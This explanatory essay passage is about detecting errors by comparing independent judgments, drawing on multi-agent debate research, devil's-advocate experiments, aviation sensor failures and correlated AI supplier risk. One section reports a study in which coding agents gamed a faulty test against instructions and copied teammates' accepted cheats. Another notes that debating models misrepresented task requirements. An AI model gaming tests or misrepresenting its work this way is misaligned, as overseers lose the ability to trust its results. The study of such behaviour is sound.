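The agents in these debates could change their answers freely. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested what happens when models have to take opposite sides. The models had to find errors in another model's work, such as a math problem that didn't meet its requirements or a claim that the other model had checked incorrectly.

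Pairs of models first judged the work separately. The weaker model was right on 18% to 77% of the cases that the better model got wrong, depending on the pair and the task. Simply comparing their judgments would have caught that share of the better model's errors.

They then had one model argue that the work contained an error and the other that it didn't, while a judge read both arguments. In an initial test with three pairs, this sharply reduced the share of real errors found and did worse than the better model alone. The debaters made overconfident claims and misrepresented the task's requirements. Having the models seek consensus instead helped only if they were about equally good. Otherwise, the stronger model tended to give up correct verdicts.

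If an assigned critic objects to every answer, its objection alone is no evidence that an answer is wrong. Only the content of the objection can help, and only if the judge can assess it. Chen and colleagues prove that debate between assigned opponents can't guarantee any improvement, because in the worst case their arguments give the judge no information. They acknowledge that other researchers have found settings in which such debates help a judge.

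In their own alternative, the two models cooperate. Each adds evidence that the other has missed, supports claims with exact quotations, and points out weaknesses in its own argument. Across six pairs, this was the only form of debate that did better on average than the stronger model alone.

That result says less about false objections, which a critic raises against correct answers. The study's main score, F2, is

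5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall),

where precision is the share of objections that are justified and recall is the share of real errors found. If half the answers contain errors, a critic that objects to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so it scores 0.83. A more careful critic with a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% scores only 0.64. A developer therefore needs to see both numbers, because a critic with a high F2 score may still waste much of a reviewer's time.

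### Experiments with people

Psychologists have asked a similar question about human groups, which sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. Each participant favored low compensation in a case and saw that two others agreed. A fourth person either agreed or argued for high compensation. Participants who heard the dissent learned either that it was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had assigned the role, but the scripted arguments were identical. Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

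In a study that preceded *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to find more support for their original view. The 2001 study measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed, and varied whether they knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Varol (2018) summarizes this research as showing that sincere dissent produced more and better solutions, while an appointed devil's advocate made little difference. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere challenge can free others to think for themselves even if the dissenter is wrong.

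Management researchers have been more positive about assigned critics. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990. His later paper with Valacich, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, reports that past research found both devil's advocacy and debate between opposing plans better than relying on an expert's unchallenged proposal.

Little of this research measured error detection. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, participants wrote strategies and recommendations for a company, which have no single right answer. Schweiger and Finger (1984) note that many comparisons between the two methods used a task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues. That task is closer to error detection, because a prediction can be wrong, but the findings were equivocal.

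The experiments are therefore better evidence about producing ideas than about finding mistakes. Sincere dissent may also have an advantage because of how people react to critics they know were assigned the role, and a model that reads an unlabeled objection may react differently. For models, the closest thing to a sincere dissenter is probably another model that has reached a different answer on its own.

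### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up each other's misconduct as well as each other's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong result, and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test. An agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong result whenever that test ran. The reported rates are for one OpenAI model in several experiments.

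| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could read it, and about a third of those agents cheated.

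Such copying also makes comparison less useful. If two agents each cheat 7% of the time and decide independently, both will cheat on about 0.5% of tasks. If each cheats 94% of the time, both will cheat on about 88% of tasks, and comparing their results on the faulty test won't expose the cheating.

The agents may have taken the "accepted" label as permission, or they may have learned how to pass the test. Vaid found support for both explanations. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the method.

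Models differed widely. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time, up from 9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may depend on the task, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test each, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

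Honest objections helped, but they had to come early. When a record contained one cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, the cheat already had an "accepted" label when the agents saw the warning, and 82% of them still cheated.

### Recording answers before discussion

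Developers can avoid much of this loss by saving each model's answer before any model sees another's. They can then flag every question where the saved answers differ, and keep the flag even if the models later agree. Discussion may still help resolve the flagged questions. Saving the answers first protects against errors that models pick up from each other, but not against those they learned from similar training data.

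Skipping the debate entirely may reduce accuracy only slightly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on exam questions, a vote on the opening answers would have used 78.4% fewer tokens than the debate and been 0.8 points less accurate, a difference well within the margin of error.

Models do need to communicate if each has only part of the evidence. In another of his experiments, five agents had to choose among four candidates. The clues they all received pointed to the wrong candidate, while the clues divided among them pointed to the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among separate agents at about the same cost. But random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and a single agent with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time. The debating agents rarely shared all their clues. For this task, it would have been better to give one model all the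 evidence. A second model could then have answered separately as a check.

Agents on a long software project can't work separately throughout, because they have to build on each other's code. For such teams, Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

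## What operating systems built on comparison have shown

Aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors have relied on comparison for decades. Their records give some idea of what happens in practice when an alarm goes off, comes too late or never comes. Most of these systems compare sensors or conventional programs, not AI models, but they also struggle to detect errors that the compared parts share.

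### Systems that can safely stop

Comparison is simplest to use in systems that can safely stop. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 airliner controls its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give the wings extra lift at low speed. Two different programs run on separate processors, and the system continuously compares their outputs. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a preset delay. The processors don't run in step, so their outputs may differ briefly even when both programs are right. The delay presumably keeps these brief differences from causing a disconnection. A longer delay would reduce false alarms but make detection slower.

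The A310's system doesn't have to identify which program is wrong, because the crew can use backup procedures to fly and land safely. Swedish State Railways used the same principle around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled points and signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red.

Bishop also describes CANDU nuclear reactors and Airbus flight controls. Each reactor has two different computer systems, each with its own way of shutting the reactor down, so neither needs the other's agreement. The flight controls use pairs of different computers in which one monitors the other. If the two disagree by more than a permitted amount, the pair shuts down and another takes over.

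Bishop also compares a pair of programs that stops on any disagreement with three programs that vote. Suppose each program independently has a 10% chance of being faulty. Both programs in a pair are then faulty 1% of the time, while at least two of three are faulty 2.8% of the time. If faulty programs always failed together, the vote would be almost three times as likely as the pair to be unsafe. But there is an 18% chance that exactly one program in the pair is faulty, and the pair may then stop when three voting programs would have carried on.

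Two correct programs can disagree. When two trains approach a junction, for example, it may be equally safe to stop either one, so each program may choose a different train. Combining their outputs signal by signal could then let both trains through. Designers can prevent this by making the programs agree at key decision points, but Bishop warns that this may make the programs less diverse.

Knight and Leveson cite a finding that about half of the European systems that used redundant software in practice had common faults. As their own experiment showed, the presence of common faults doesn't establish how often programs fail together.

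### The A320 lost off Perpignan

An airliner can't stop in midair, so its computers have to select which readings to use. On November 27, 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The crew was checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand, according to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

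The A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. The flight computers normally prevent this by limiting how far the pilot can raise the nose. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two of the BEA's investigators, explains that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight.

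According to the BEA's final report, which James Albright's case study quotes at length, the sensors stuck within two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal values for cruising. The monitoring system gave no warning because they had stuck at almost the same time and angle.

About 40 minutes later, the crew tested the stall protection by letting the aircraft slow down at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000. The frozen sensors still showed a safe angle, so the protection never came on. The third sensor was working and set off a stall warning, but the recording ended only 62 seconds later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

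The BEA found that the blockage of the two frozen sensors disabled the protection and that the third sensor was working when the warning sounded. It did not find that the frozen sensors had led the computers to reject the third.

Another comparison exposed the problem that comparing the sensors had missed. The aircraft's computers estimated its weight in two ways, one using the angle of attack and the other subtracting the fuel used from the takeoff weight. The frozen sensors made the first estimate wrong but didn't affect the second. Bishop recommends this kind of diversity, in which systems do different jobs, as a defense against mistakes in the requirements. A message to check the weight appeared, but nobody noticed it. The message didn't identify the frozen sensors, so even an attentive crew would have had to work out the cause.

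A third comparison made things worse. After the stall warning, the aircraft rolled and pitched so much that its airspeed readings diverged. The control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and switched to a simpler mode, which no longer adjusted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail automatically. The stabilizer was at its full nose-up position, and the captain didn't move it by hand and couldn't control the nose with the stick alone. Disconnecting the slats and flaps on the A310 after a disagreement left the crew with a safe fallback, but this change of mode took away an automatic function during an emergency.

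The frozen sensors were only part of the reason for the crash. The official cause, quoted in *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, was that the crew lost control after an improvised test, which they did not stop before the aircraft stalled. Contributing factors included the low altitude and the use of a program of checks designed for trained test crews.

### Two frozen sensors against a working one

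Six years later, an airliner's computers did reject the only working sensor. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes an Airbus A321 that left Bilbao with 109 people on board. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze as it climbed.

The flight computers averaged the three readings and rejected any sensor too far from the average. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two in later calculations. The third sensor therefore affected the comparison but not the angle the computers used to fly the aircraft.

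This rule works when one sensor fails, but it rejects the correct sensor when the other two freeze at the same value. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are stuck at 4.5 degrees and sensor 3 correctly reads 1.5. The average is 3.5, so sensor 3 is 2 degrees away from it and the frozen sensors are only 1 degree away. When two readings match, the third is always twice as far from the average as they are, so it reaches the threshold first.

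| Local time | What happened on the A321 |
|---|---|
| 7:56–7:57 | Sensors 1 and 2 froze |
| 8:03:52 | The crew switched off the autopilot, and the nose began to drop |
| 8:04:54 | The computers rejected sensor 3 |
| 8:11 | An automatic message sent all three readings to technicians on the ground |
| 8:36 | The crew switched off the unit that processed sensor 3's readings, with no effect |
| 8:52 | The technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen |
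| 8:59 | The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, and the aircraft flew level without constant pulling on the stick |

The stall protection on the A321 came on when it wasn't needed, whereas at Perpignan it failed to come on when the crew needed it. The angle that triggers the protection gets smaller as the aircraft flies faster, and it had fallen to 4.2 degrees while the computers were still using a frozen value of about 4.5. As soon as the autopilot was off, the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the commander stopped the descent, and he had to keep pulling back on the stick to hold it level.

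The comparison did not provide an early warning. The computers rejected sensor 3, which was working, more than eight minutes after the first sensor froze and about a minute after the nose began to drop. A lower threshold would only have made them reject it sooner, but it could have given people an earlier alarm if the alarm had shown all three readings without identifying one as faulty. The crew saw a failure message for sensor 3, and the technicians at first suggested checking the readings and, if necessary, switching off that sensor's unit. They identified the likely fault only after looking at the readings.

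Switching off the unit for sensor 2 worked because the computers had already rejected the one for sensor 3. With only one unit left, the flight controls changed to a mode without this stall protection. A month later, Airbus told operators to switch off two of the three units if the problem occurred, and Europe's aviation regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day.

A US Department of Transportation rule requires Airbus's A318, A319, A320 and A321 aircraft to have newer flight-computer software that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The rule's summary doesn't explain how the software detects them, but in principle a computer could check each sensor against its own earlier readings. A sensor that shows exactly the same angle for several minutes while the aircraft climbs and turns is suspect, even if a second sensor gives the same reading.

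### Alarms that people missed or couldn't use

Sensors affected by the same fault can still give different readings. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, examined a flight on which blocked drain holes caused wrong readings in all three airspeed systems at various times during takeoff and climb. The crew didn't notice the errors, but the aircraft's systems detected them and disconnected the autopilot. One of the resulting alerts was an instruction to compare the three airspeeds, but the screen had too little room and other messages at first pushed it out of view. The aircraft landed safely.

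Detecting bad data early doesn't always prevent an accident. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the flight control system rejected the unreliable data, as its designers had intended. The crew still had to fly without that data, and the aircraft descended from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

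A comparison can also come years after the evidence first appears. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* describes two flights in February 2018 on which the crew received alerts. AeroInside's *Transavia France B738 at Paris on Feb 8th 2018* quotes investigators who found that the right angle-of-attack sensor had started to malfunction by March 2015, a few weeks after the airline received the aircraft. Its readings changed in larger and larger steps, while the left sensor's readings moved much more freely.

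The evidence was therefore in the flight recordings almost three years before these alerts. The fault was less visible in the recordings of the two February flights than in earlier ones. The investigators found the fault by comparing how the two sensors behaved over a long period. An airline that routinely made this comparison might find a faulty sensor well before it caused trouble in flight.

### Separate AI products with the same suppliers

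Airlines know which sensors feed which computers, but companies that buy AI products often have no similar diagram for those products. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announces a report, written with Zurich Insurance Group, on weaknesses shared by seemingly independent AI systems. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) summarizes the report's two main concerns.

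Concentration risk arises when different products depend on the same supplier. Two AI applications from different companies may use the same model or cloud service, so one interruption can stop both. Correlation risk arises when systems keep running but make similar bad decisions because they have similar training data, assumptions or decision rules. This can happen without a shared supplier.

The two risks call for different precautions. People soon notice a cloud outage because the products stop responding, and they need a backup that doesn't use the same service. But if two loan-screening products approve the same bad loan, everything appears to be working. A bank that bought both could be running the same model twice without knowing it.

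The report recommends mapping which models, data sources and infrastructure each business process depends on. Such a map would show that two products use the same model. It would be less useful for finding errors shared by apparently unrelated models, such as the Google and Writer models on the HELM leaderboard. The company would have to test the products on cases with known answers to find those errors.

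The report also discusses AI agents that can start transactions or change records without approval. A disagreement alarm protects against such an agent's errors only if the models are compared before the agent acts. If a second model reviews payments at the end of the day, it may be too late to recover the money.

Insurers also have reason to worry about shared errors. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of a loss from AI in a given year. It should expect an average of one claim a year, and rarely more than a few if the losses are independent. But if all 100 companies rely on the same model and a flaw in it affects them all, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 100 at once. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a white paper that raises a similar concern and notes that these losses wouldn't have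 the clear geographic limits of a natural disaster.

The evidence for these concerns is still weak. Zurich and St. Gallen based their report on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. They didn't measure how often AI systems fail together or how much such failures cost. The interviews can help identify dependencies that a company should check, but they can't show whether buying from several suppliers would prevent joint failures.

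### Errors that leave no record

The aviation cases are much more detailed, but they don't give a failure rate either, because investigators usually learn about a shared error only after it causes trouble. The A321's sensors were stuck for about an hour and a half, until the aircraft began its final descent. The manufacturer examined them with the BFU present and found no damage, dirt or defect that would explain the blockage. If the stall protection hadn't activated, the flight might have ended normally, with a flat line in the flight recordings as the only sign of the fault.

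This can make comparison look much better than it is. Suppose a system makes 100 errors. Comparison exposes 60, and the operators log all of them. Of the 40 it misses, only two cause accidents that anyone investigates. The records then contain 62 errors, and comparison appears to have caught 97% of them, although it caught only 60% of all the errors the system made.

Accident reports can also be biased against comparison, because they leave out most of its successes. When two railway programs disagree and the signals turn red, the train waits, and there may be nothing to investigate. The cases from Perpignan and Bilbao are therefore good evidence of how comparison can fail, but they don't show that it fails often or that aircraft would be safer without it.

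Estimating how often errors go unnoticed requires checking uneventful cases too. BFU began doing this after the A321 incident by obtaining airlines' analyses of past flight data, which were meant to show how often individual sensors had wrongly given constant readings. The airlines had used different methods, which BFU didn't fully know, and BFU had not yet estimated how likely a similar incident was.

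The same search is harder with AI models, because models that agree on a wrong answer don't leave a recognizable pattern the way a frozen sensor does. An operator would have to check a random sample of the agreed answers. If 6 of 300 were wrong, they could estimate that about 2% of all agreed answers were wrong.
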